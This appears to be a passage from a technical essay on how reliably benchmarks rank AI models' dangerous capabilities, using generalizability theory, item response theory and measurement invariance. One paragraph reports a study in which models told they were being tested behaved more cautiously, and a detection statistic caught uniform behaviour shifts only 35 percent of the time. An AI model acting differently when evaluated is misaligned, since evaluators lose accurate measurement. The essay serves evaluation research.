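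Main effects cancel out only if every model is tested on the same tasks with the same scaffolds. If a company tests its new model with a good scaffold and the reference model with a poor one, the measured difference between the models includes the difference between the scaffolds. Public leaderboards often have this problem, because developers submit results from whichever scaffold they prefer.

### A worked example

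Let *n*ₜ be the number of tasks, *n*ₛ the number of scaffolds, and V the variance from each source. If every model attempts every task once with every scaffold, the errors are:

Relative error = V(model × task)/*n*ₜ + V(model × scaffold)/*n*ₛ + V(residual)/(*n*ₜ*n*ₛ)

Absolute error = relative error + V(task)/*n*ₜ + V(scaffold)/*n*ₛ + V(task × scaffold)/(*n*ₜ*n*ₛ)

Reliability is V(model)/(V(model) + error), where the error can be relative or absolute. Relative error gives the reliability of the models' ranking, called the generalizability coefficient. Absolute error gives the reliability of their score levels, called the index of dependability, which is never higher than the generalizability coefficient.

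The table below is a worked example for an invented test with 100 tasks and two scaffolds. The variances are on the log-odds scale, which allows effects on easy and hard tasks to be added. The usual statistical model for pass-or-fail results sets the residual variance at π²/3, or about 3.29.

| Source | Variance (invented) | Contribution to relative error | Contribution to absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
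| Model × task | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Model × scaffold | 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Residual | 3.29 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Task | 2.0 | none | 0.020 |
| Scaffold | 0.5 | none | 0.250 |
| Task × scaffold | 0 | none | 0 |
| Total error | | 0.174 | 0.444 |

The variance between models is 1.0, so reliability is 0.85 (1/1.174) for the ranking and 0.69 (1/1.444) for the level. The residual is the largest variance in the table, but it contributes little error because it is averaged over 200 runs. The scaffold effects are averaged over only two scaffolds, so they account for most of the error in both columns.

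The next table shows what the evaluator would gain from other designs.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability of ranking | Reliability of level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 33 | 6 | 198 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.87 | 0.71 |

With about 200 runs per model, six scaffolds and 33 tasks give a more reliable ranking than two scaffolds and any number of tasks. This comparison ignores the cost of building the scaffolds, which may exceed the cost of the runs.

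These reliabilities must be converted before they can be compared with Kendall's tau. If the models' levels and the errors both follow normal distributions, a test with a reliability of 0.85 puts about 87 percent of pairs of models in the right order. Two such tests, each with its own tasks and scaffolds, would agree on the order of about 82 percent of pairs, which is an expected tau of 0.65. Both tests would need a reliability of about 0.99 to reach an expected tau of 0.9. A cut-off of 0.9 is therefore very demanding if the variant uses new scaffolds as well as new tasks.

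### What the method found on agent leaderboards

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public set of results from Princeton University. The data cover 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks by 54 models with 13 scaffolds. Different reasoning settings of one model count as separate models. The tasks come from nine general agent benchmarks, none of which tests dangerous capabilities.

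Many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing. Each benchmark was run with only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Comparisons across benchmarks are still possible because nine of the models appear on every benchmark and one scaffold appears on eight.

Hardy and colleagues handled the gaps with a Bayesian model, which starts with loose assumptions about the size of each variance and updates them using the data. It treats the log-odds of success on each attempt as the sum of a task effect, a model effect, a scaffold effect and an interaction for each pair of these. Estimates for models and scaffolds with few results draw partly on the results of the others. The analysis gives a range of plausible values for each variance, and therefore for each reliability. They fitted the Bayesian model to each benchmark separately, then to all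 nine together with extra terms for differences between benchmarks.

They calculated reliability for ranking the underlying models, as in the worked example, and for ranking systems, which are particular combinations of a model and a scaffold. A ranking of systems is meant to reflect the scaffold's effects, so these move from the error to the signal. The signal becomes V(model) + V(scaffold) + V(model × scaffold), and the error is the sum of V(model × task), V(task × scaffold) and V(residual), divided by the number of tasks. In the invented example, the reliability is 1.8/(1.8 + 0.041), or 0.98, for systems, compared with 0.85 for models.

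The real differences were often much larger. The table gives the median estimates from Hardy and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Subject | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing scientific results | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
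| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Software repair | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | Web research | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Web browsing | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

A large test with small error bars can be a poor guide to which model is better. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks, but its ranking of models is the least reliable. By the same conversion as before, its reliability of 0.148 means about 63 percent of model pairs are in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. CORE-Bench Hard has the most reliable ranking, with only 45 tasks.

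Hardy and colleagues also introduced inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how well two randomly chosen scaffolds agree about the models when both use the same tasks. The formula is:

(V(model) + V(model × task)/*n*ₜ) / (V(model) + V(model × task)/*n*ₜ + V(model × scaffold) + V(residual)/*n*ₜ)

The interaction between models and tasks counts as agreement here because both scaffolds use the same tasks. The invented test scores 0.75. The real benchmarks ranged from 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard. These figures are very uncertain because each benchmark had only a few scaffolds. For example, the 95 percent interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

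Some of the benchmarks provide almost no information about scaffold effects. USACO has 13 models and 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model used both scaffolds. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 24 models and 26 combinations. The estimates for these two benchmarks depend heavily on the statistical model's assumptions. The customer-service data may also be flawed. They include a scaffold that shows the model worked examples, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that the official scaffold of this type uses examples that overlap with the airline test. Part of the apparent scaffold effect may therefore come from leaked answers.

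*Agent psychometrics* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. It estimated the ability of 38 models first from results with one fixed scaffold, then from all 112 combinations of model and scaffold, separating out the scaffold's effect. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.974. But each model had been tested with only three scaffolds on average, including the fixed one, so the two sets shared much of their data. The paper suggests that the small number of scaffolds may explain the very high correlation.

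### What more tasks and more benchmarks can add

As the number of tasks grows, every error term divided by *n*ₜ shrinks towards zero. The interaction between models and scaffolds remains, so the reliability of the ranking can't exceed V(model)/(V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/*n*ₛ). In the results above, the largest gain in reliability from unlimited tasks would be 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, and the gain on Online-Mind2Web would be only 0.005.

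Adding benchmarks helped more. Hardy and colleagues projected that, with the same total number of tasks, the reliability of the models' ranking would rise from about 0.44 for one benchmark to 0.75 for all nine, because an advantage that a model has on only one benchmark partly averages out. Their average estimates imply a limit here too, of about 0.82 with one scaffold and unlimited benchmarks and tasks.

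Spreading the tasks across benchmarks also saves money. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, while about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. Rankings from random subsets of 15 tasks per benchmark had an average tau of 0.80 with the full ranking, and 83 percent of the subsets had the same leading model as the full set. These two figures are somewhat inflated because each subset's tasks are also in the full set.

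Hardy and colleagues also compared their estimates with four outside benchmarks. The average tau was 0.79 for the estimated model effects and 0.46 for simple average scores. Each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was statistically clear on its own.

An evaluator of dangerous capabilities could get a steadier ranking by pooling several cyber benchmarks instead of enlarging one. Adding customer-service tests to the pool would also make the ranking steadier, but it would no longer be a ranking of hacking ability. Reliability also depends on how well each benchmark separates the models. Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard reduced the pooled reliability more than leaving out any other benchmark, because it separated the models so well.

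Absolute scores were much less reliable than rankings. For several benchmarks, their reliability stayed near zero no matter how many tasks were added, and Hardy and colleagues concluded that the data could not support any reliable absolute scoring. They used raw pass rates instead of log-odds for this analysis, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the table above. One possible reason for the result is that, in the combined model, about 60 percent of the variation came from how hard the benchmarks and tasks were, and only about 3 percent came from lasting differences between models. Differences in difficulty cancel out when models take the same tasks, but they can move a score across a fixed threshold.

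Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES* that if a safety threshold is 25 percent, few people would call a model harmless at 24.9 percent and dangerous at 25.1. They recommend basing decisions on probabilities instead of a single score. If a rule sets an absolute threshold for the underlying model, the probability should account for new scaffolds as well as new tasks, which can make it much less certain.

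These reliabilities depend on the panel of models as well as the test, because V(model) is small when the models are nearly equal. They also depend on the scaffolds, which aren't a random sample because developers often design a scaffold for one benchmark.

### The closest results for cyber and biology

No published study appears to have estimated this full set of variances for a major cyber or biology evaluation. Hardy and colleagues checked their pooled result on a second collection, the Harbor Index, which includes a few biology tasks. They had to leave out its CyberGym benchmark because it had only two tasks, and they did not report reliability separately for biology.

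*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest cyber equivalent, a joint exercise by government AI institutes. The institutes gave two unnamed open models ten attempts at each task in CyBench and in InterCode, an easier set of 79 tasks, and then varied the settings. They analysed the results with HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for the same general kind of Bayesian model.

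The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success, while changing the prompt or removing one of the tools had no significant effect. On InterCode, Model E led Model F with all three prompts, by 11 points with the standard prompt and by 6 and 12 points with the other two. Raising the temperature lowered Model E's success rate but had little effect on Model F's, which is an interaction between model and temperature.

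This is mildly encouraging for rankings, but the changes were small. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python, for example, the models ran it through the command line instead. The exercise also compared only one pair of models, which is too few to estimate how much models vary.

*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) made larger changes, running one model on CyBench with several different scaffolds. With each scaffold, the model solved some challenges that it missed with others. Similarly, in the data from Hardy and colleagues, the choice of scaffold probably had more effect than the choice of model on which tasks were solved. But a study with one model can't show whether scaffolds change how models rank, and with a single run per challenge, some of the differences may be luck.

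In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models with and without three scaffolds, using benchmarks for tendencies such as bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The type of scaffold explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in results, but the same scaffold could affect models very differently. With one scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on sycophancy and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. That 35.6-point relative shift is almost as large as the 38-point range across all six models without a scaffold. The reliability of a combined safety score was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.88, so such a score could be nearly useless or very good.

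To estimate these effects for a dangerous capability, an evaluator would need to run every model with every scaffold on the same tasks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses this design for science agents. On CyBench, running six models with three scaffolds on 40 tasks would take 720 runs. Three scaffolds would give only a rough estimate of the variance, but the results would show whether the models' order changed between scaffolds.

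### Choosing what to measure

The same results from Online-Mind2Web have a reliability of 0.97 for ranking systems and 0.15 for ranking models. An evaluator therefore has to decide, before calculating anything, whether the safety decision is about the bare model, the product as sold, or the model as used by its most capable misuser.

The bare model is the right thing to evaluate if the conclusion has to hold for scaffolds that nobody has built yet. For example, a government might want to know which country's models are ahead, whatever software people later put around them. The evaluator should then test each model with several scaffolds and count differences in results across scaffolds as error.

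The product is the right thing to test if the company controls the scaffold and users can't replace it. Testing that one system gives a precise result, but the result may no longer hold once the company updates the scaffold. It also doesn't cover customers who buy direct access to the model and build their own scaffolds. Testing the model without a scaffold is not a safe substitute. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls it a strong and unsubstantiated assumption that a model's answers to questions reveal how it will behave as an agent, although it describes its own evidence against the assumption as preliminary.

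Most decisions about dangerous capabilities concern misuse, and a capable misuser would pick the best scaffold for the model. Suppose model X scores 40, 42 and 44 percent with three scaffolds, and model Y scores 20, 25 and 60 percent. X has the higher average, 42 percent to 35, but Y is more useful to an attacker who can find or build the third scaffold. The formulas above concern average scores, so a high reliability would not mean that X is the more dangerous model.

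A model's best score across several scaffolds is usually too high, because the scores are noisy and luck helps determine which one is highest. The evaluator should therefore choose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and measure the model's performance with that scaffold on another. Trying more scaffolds also tends to raise the best score, so, as with retraining, any extra effort should go into the new model and not the reference model.

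In biology, evaluations often need to measure a person working with a model, so differences between people become another source of variation. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines material uplift as the increase in capability that a model gives an adversary beyond what other public tools make possible. The same paper describes a RAND trial in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The trial found no significant difference in the viability of their plans, but with so few teams, differences in skill could have hidden a real effect of the 2023 models.

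The trial in which ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3 had a similar weakness. Each person used only one model, so differences in skill between participants did not cancel out. The participant who earned most of the Kimi K3 group's points might have done just as well with Beam. Having everyone use both models, on different tasks and in varying order, would remove much of this error, although people might learn from the first task.

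Reflection studied novices and a single pathogen, and notes that the results may not apply to other threats. The trial also involved no laboratory work, so it could not test practical skill or whether the plans would succeed. A model that explains the basics well may help novices most, while another may be more useful to experts who already know them. Testing more novices would not reveal such an interaction between people and models.

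## Testing whether the items measure the same thing in every model

A score is an average over items, so two models can get similar scores by passing different items. If a new version of the test has a different mix of items, the models' order may change, no matter how many tasks and scaffolds the evaluator averages over. Evaluators can use item response theory, which exam boards apply to tests such as the GRE, to look for this problem in the answers to individual items.

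### How likely a model is to pass each item

Item response theory gives each model an ability, written θ, and each item a curve that shows the chance of passing it at every level of ability. In the Rasch model, the simplest version, items differ only in their difficulty, *b*:

*P* = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes it half the time. One more unit of ability raises the probability to 73 percent, and one unit less lowers it to 27 percent.

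The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, *a*, which sets how steep the curve is:

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

When *a* is 2, one extra unit of ability raises the chance from 50 to 88 percent, so the item separates models near its difficulty more sharply. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted these curves to eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination, *a*, varied about tenfold within each one. The Rasch model, which assumes equal discrimination, fitted significantly worse on all eight.

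Researchers can't observe these quantities directly, so they use software to estimate them together from a table of which models passed which items. Only the difference between θ and *b* affects the chance of passing, so the zero point is arbitrary, and researchers usually set it at the average model in their panel. An ability of 1 therefore describes a model's standing in that panel, not how dangerous it is.

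### Why the order should survive a change of items

Models keep the same order of expected scores on any selection of items if three conditions hold:

- One ability: a single ability determines each model's chance of passing every item.
- Rising curves: more ability always means a higher chance of passing.
- Shared curves: each item has the same curve for all models.

Suppose that model X has more ability than model Y.

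1. Since there is one ability and the curves are shared, the two models' chances of passing an item are two points on the same curve.
2. Since the curve rises, X has the higher chance. This is true of every item.
3. A model's expected score on a set of items is the average of its chances of passing them. X has the higher chance on each item, so X also has the higher average, whichever items the evaluator selects.

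The argument works for any rising curve, not only the two above. The items don't have to be independent, because related items make scores noisier without changing the expected scores. But both models must take the same items, and the evaluator must select them without looking at the results. Someone who keeps only the items that Y passed and X failed will put Y first regardless of ability.

If two models swap places between versions by more than chance can explain, at least one of the three conditions must be false. But the order can stay the same even when a condition is false. The test may measure two abilities that rise together across the models in the panel, which is common when general ability drives both. Or a model may have memorised answers that appear in both versions, which gives it the same unearned lead in each.

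Qian and colleagues offer a rough check on whether curves rise by counting how often a larger model fails a question that a smaller model from the same family passes. Converting their published scores back into rates gives a reversal in about 1 percent of comparisons on ARC, a set of science questions, and 12 percent on SIQA, which asks about social situations. Some of these reversals would happen even if every curve rose. If the larger model has a 70 percent chance of passing a question and the smaller one 50 percent, the larger fails and the smaller passes 15 percent of the time.

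A better check of an item is to sort the models into bands by their scores on all the other items and see whether the item's pass rate rises from band to band. Fitting the two-parameter model usually doesn't provide this check, because researchers restrict *a* to positive values and so assume that the curves rise. That assumption is doubtful for some dangerous-capability items. If more capable models are more likely to refuse a question about viruses, the pass rate on that question may fall as ability increases.

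### Two abilities in one test

Suppose a cyber test contains some tasks about finding software flaws and others about exploiting them. Model A has an ability of 1 at finding flaws and 0 at exploiting them, and model B has the reverse. On tasks of average difficulty (*b* = 0), each model passes 73 percent of the kind it is better at and 50 percent of the other kind.

| Share of finding tasks | Share of exploiting tasks | Model A | Model B |
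|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 66% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| 30% | 70% | 57% | 66% |

Every item in this example works properly, and every curve rises with the relevant ability. The order of the models still depends on the mix of items, because the items violate the condition that they all measure one ability. Adding more tasks in the same proportions would make each version's ranking more certain without bringing the rankings into agreement.

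To choose between the orders, an evaluator has to know what an attacker would use the model for. If an attack requires the model to find a flaw and then exploit it, and the two steps are independent, A and B each succeed 37 percent of the time (73 percent of 50 percent), even though each version of the test ranks one model above the other.

A reversal of this size is also easy to miss. With 200 tasks per version and unrelated errors, each nine-point lead is only about twice its standard error, so the evaluator would have about a 50% chance of establishing each lead and about a 25% chance of establishing both.

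The second "ability" can be something other than a skill, such as a preference for one answer. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. It used a statistical method that places items close together when the same models tend to do unexpectedly well on them. Nearby items often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". Some models therefore seem to gain from preferring one answer, and a new version with more "No" items could change the models' ranking without any difference in their reasoning. Across four benchmarks, the pattern was stronger when the researchers scored the letter of the chosen option instead of its text.

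### Measurement invariance

The condition of shared curves is closely related to measurement invariance, which means that test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. William Meredith published the standard definition in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write it as

*F*(*X* | ξ = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ = *y*)

Here *X* is the set of answers, ξ is the ability, *g* is the group, and *F* describes how likely the answers are. If an evaluator already knows a model's ability, learning which laboratory made the model should not change their prediction of its answers.

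Researchers usually test for invariance in stages, with a linear model of the score on each item *i*:

*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The loading, λ, is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. The intercept, α, is the expected score at an ability of zero, and ε is noise. For pass/fail items, discrimination corresponds to the loading and difficulty corresponds to the intercept.

There are three main levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

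- Configural invariance means that the same items measure the same abilities in each group. Without it, researchers can't compare scores across groups at all, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a health questionnaire.
- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. One extra unit of ability then has the same meaning in each group, as *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains for survey data.
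- Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. *The latent structure of depressive symptoms* describes this as the minimum for comparing the average levels of two groups.

Metric invariance is not enough to rank models from different groups, because the intercepts can still differ. If one laboratory's models score eight points higher than equally able models from another, a less capable model can outrank a more capable one, as can also happen when answers leak.

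| Comparison | Invariance that guarantees a correct result |
|---|---|
| The order of models within one group | None between groups, but the three conditions must hold within the group |
| The size of ability gaps in one group against those in another | Metric |
| The order of models from different groups | Scalar |
| A model's level against a fixed mark | Scalar, plus evidence of what the mark means |

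Without scalar invariance, a ranking of two models from different groups can still be correct if the gap between them is larger than the bias. An evaluator who relies on such a ranking should estimate how large the bias could be.

The items are more likely to measure the same thing when a company compares its new model with an older one from the same family than when a government compares models from different laboratories, because the company's two models probably share much of their training data and refusal training. The company should still check for differences between the two, especially if only the new model reasons step by step before answering.

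Some social scientists think researchers rely too much on invariance tests. The political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that these tests penalise measures on which groups differ greatly. Scores near the end of a scale have little room to vary, which weakens the correlations that the tests examine. Welzel and colleagues would instead check whether a measure predicts what it should. Their critics reply that this check already assumes the scores are comparable. The concern about compressed scores also applies to AI, because strong models may all score close to 100 percent. An evaluator should therefore check for a ceiling before concluding that a test measures something different in those models.

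### Testing for items that favour one group

An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if models of equal ability from different groups have different chances of passing it. Comparing raw pass rates can't establish this, because one group may simply be more capable. A common procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the groups, such as models from two laboratories.
2. Choose "anchor" items that should behave alike in both groups, and use them to put the groups' abilities on one scale.
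3. Estimate the difficulty of every other item separately in each group.
4. Test whether each difference in difficulty is larger than its error, with a correction for the number of items tested.

Suppose an item is one unit harder for one laboratory's models than for another's. If a model from the second laboratory passes the item half the time, an equally able model from the first passes it 27 percent of the time. Possible causes include leaked answers and refusals.

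The same procedure works for comparing model families and for comparing reasoning with non-reasoning models. In the second comparison, an evaluator can sometimes switch step-by-step reasoning on and off in the same model, which removes differences in training. Reasoning will probably raise scores on most items, and this general gain counts as ability. An item has DIF if its scores rise much more or much less than those on the anchors.

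This dependence on anchors limits what the test can find. If one laboratory's models have already seen every item, including the anchors, they score higher on all of them, and the analysis attributes the whole advantage to greater ability. The test also can't distinguish a group of models that refuses all kinds of items equally often from a group that is less capable. Evaluators need other evidence to rule out these explanations, such as results on items written after the models' training ended.

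Fonseca Rivera and colleagues encountered the same limitation when they checked single models for suspicious patterns of answers. They used a "person-fit" statistic, which measures how improbable a model's answers are given its estimated ability. Failing easy items while passing hard ones, for example, is improbable. The researchers told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, which made them refuse more requests. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of normal models, the statistic detected 90 percent of runs in which a model changed its behaviour on only one category of harm, but just 35 percent of runs in which it changed its behaviour on every item, because the model then looked like a normal one with a different ability.

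### Human tests and language models

Early applications of these methods concerned personality. By 2023, many researchers were giving language models questionnaires designed for people and reporting the results as personality traits. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the questionnaires worked the same way for models as for people.

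They first compared three models with about a million people on a 50-item questionnaire. It includes pairs of opposite statements, so a person who agrees with one should usually disagree with the other. The models tended to agree with both. On a five-point scale, this bias toward agreeing was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and averaged near zero for people. GPT-4's bias was within the human range but higher than 89 percent of people's.

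The researchers then had the models answer a newer questionnaire while imitating 100 different people. Human answers to it form five groups of related items, one for each trait, but no model's answers formed these groups. This is a failure of configural invariance, so a model's score for extraversion can't be compared with a person's.

Sühr and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to exams and benchmarks, and call on researchers to stop using human tests on AI. They accept that benchmarks can rank models trained on the same data, but doubt that a benchmark measures one trait even among language models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry, so law makes up 85 percent of the questions on the two subjects. Training a model on legal texts would raise its average score, but few people would say it had increased the model's general intelligence. This example has the same structure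 as the two-ability cyber test.

In dangerous-capability evaluations, the argument applies most directly to comparisons with human experts, because people and models are very different groups. o4-mini may be an example. It beat the experts on one of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's two protocol tests and lost to them on the other. The reversal could come from skill at multiple-choice questions, from the tests measuring different abilities, or from items that are easier for models than for equally knowledgeable people. Whatever the cause, beating experts on one such test is weak evidence that a model has passed expert level in general.

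Writing new tests for AI solves only part of the problem, because a test can have a consistent structure across models and still not measure what its name suggests. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote a questionnaire about behaviours on which language models are known to differ, such as refusing harmless requests. The answers formed five groups of items that reappeared when Contreras split the data in half. But the models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of how the models behaved.

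### Translated tests

The most extensive DIF test on language models concerns translation. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models the same mathematics problems in 11 languages and the same academic questions in seven. They used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty as anchors and compared the rest with the English originals.

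On average, 48 percent of the tested mathematics items and 32 percent of the academic ones changed significantly in difficulty, after allowing for some languages being harder overall. For the items that changed, the typical shift altered the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points. Swahili had the highest share of changed academic items, at 69 percent.

Rankings were much more stable than one might expect from these figures. The researchers used the Rasch model in one language to select half the items, then compared the models' ranking on those items with their ranking on the full test in another language. Among models they had left out when fitting the curves, the median rank correlation was 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for academic questions.

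Both results can be true under the order-preservation argument. In this study the groups are languages, and the same models take the test in each one. If translation makes an item harder for every model, the item's curve changes but is still the same for all of them, so the order of the models does not change. A more worrying result for rankings would be Chinese laboratories' models doing better on the Chinese items than equally able American models, but this analysis did not test for that.

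The mathematics items' order by discrimination varied more across the 11 languages than their order by difficulty. Kendall's W was 0.19 for discrimination and 0.54 for difficulty, and unrelated orders would give about 0.09. An item that separates strong models from weak ones in English may barely separate them in Telugu. An evaluator who shortens a test by keeping the most discriminating English items should check them again in each language.

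No published study appears to have run a formal DIF test between laboratories, or between reasoning and non-reasoning models. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language benchmark, ran a related check. It had used models from five companies to help select grammar items, which could have put other models from those companies at a disadvantage, so it rescored every model on items selected without each company's model in turn. Google's models gained 0.022 more than the others, on a measure where 1 is perfect, and OpenAI's gained 0.014 less. Both differences were smaller than the noise in a single model's score. The check covers only bias from item selection, so it can't rule out other differences between the companies' models.

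### Item response models on safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether several safety benchmarks measure one ability. They estimated the ability of 134 models separately on each benchmark, then used factor analysis to find how many underlying abilities could explain the correlations between these estimates. A single factor explained 47 percent of the variation and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77 percent. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but say the data don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three.

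Some of the benchmarks ranked models in roughly opposite orders. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 with each other. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, were between −0.67 and −0.77. A company could therefore move its model up or down a combined safety ranking by changing how many items came from each benchmark. These benchmarks test how models behave rather than what they can do, so dangerous capabilities may have a simpler structure, but it would take a similar analysis to show that.

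In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 29 models on 1,273 items from a dangerous-capability test, the biology part of WMDP. Discrimination varied more across these items than on any of their other five benchmarks, so relatively few items accounted for most of the separation between models. When they chose items to suit each model, 78 items were enough to get an average rank correlation of 0.90 with the full test.

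This helps save money, but it doesn't show that the items measure one ability. The researchers assumed a single ability for each benchmark and list this as a limitation. The estimated abilities ranked models almost exactly as the raw scores did, but both came from the same answers, so they would probably have agreed closely whatever the items measured. Models may also be able to answer the most discriminating WMDP items from the options alone. The fitted curves can't show whether an item separates models by their knowledge of biology or by their skill at multiple-choice tests.

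### Few models and no agreed population

Exam boards estimate item curves from thousands of students, but dangerous-capability evaluations often have fewer than ten models. The curves are hard to estimate even in large studies of language models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, each with fewer than 100, and fitted the curves separately. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28 percent of that discrimination in the other half on one benchmark and 38 percent on another. Adding assumptions that pulled extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68 and 76 percent.

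DIF tests need even more models, because they divide the panel into groups. Under the Rasch model, even if every model's ability matches the item's difficulty and the evaluator knows those abilities exactly, the standard error of the difference in the item's difficulty between two groups of *n* models is 2√(2/*n*). With eight models from each laboratory, the item's difficulty would have to differ by about two logits to reach significance, which is the difference between a 50 percent and an 88 percent chance of passing. With 50 models in each group, a difference between 50 and 69 percent would be enough. Running each model several times reduces the chance variation in its own results but provides no information about other models from the same laboratory.

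Many models are also closely related, since developers often build new models from existing ones. Sühr and colleagues (2026) note that the roughly 4,500 models on one leaderboard were built from far fewer original models, so they provide less evidence than 4,500 independent models would.

Contreras's study deals with this in two ways. It ran each of its 25 models 30 times but weighted the runs so that each model counted as one test-taker. It also repeated the analysis without each of the 17 developers in turn. At least 90 percent of the items stayed in their original groups each time. However, the structure of one group, on verbosity, weakened considerably without OpenAI's four models, so it may not apply to other developers' models.

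Deciding which models the results should describe is a harder problem. A national exam has a defined population, such as students of a certain age, so its designers can draw a representative sample. Language models have no agreed population, and new ones quickly replace those in any sample. Researchers also disagree about whether to treat a model as one individual or as a population of characters that vary with the prompt. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that an item's estimated difficulty and discrimination depend on the models tested. Curves estimated from last year's models may therefore not fit this year's.

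An evaluator with six models can't fit reliable curves, but can still use the order-preservation argument. Before testing, they can divide the items into parts that might need different skills, such as finding flaws and exploiting them. After testing, they can compare the models' order on each part. If the order differs more than chance would explain, the evaluator should report the parts separately, because any overall ranking depends on how many items come from each part.

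This check is especially useful when a decision depends on only two models. If the new model is truly weaker than the reference on every part, no mix of those parts can put it ahead. The EU Code's benchmark-by-benchmark comparison with a reference model works the same way. However, results on smaller parts are less precise. Dividing 200 tasks into two equal parts makes the standard error on each part about 40 percent larger, so a few broad parts are better than many narrow ones.

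## Checking that the order reflects the dangerous capability and not general ability

When models finish in the same order on every part of a test, general ability may explain the agreement, because stronger models do better on almost everything. A hacking test and a set of crosswords would probably rank models similarly, even though crosswords don't measure whether a model could break into a company's network. Two hacking tests could likewise agree because both reflect general ability.

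### How closely unrelated benchmarks agree

*Benchmark scores are well correlated*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports how strongly models' scores correlate across 15 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills. The median Spearman correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks in the same category rank about 80 percent of model pairs in the same order, and two in different categories about 75 percent.

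These figures suggest a floor for agreement between two tests, just as a noise ceiling estimates the maximum. Two danger tests that share only general ability might still reach a rho of about 0.7. However, the floor depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks has results for models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart in age will rank in a similar order on almost any test. An evaluator should therefore estimate the floor from the same models used in the danger tests.

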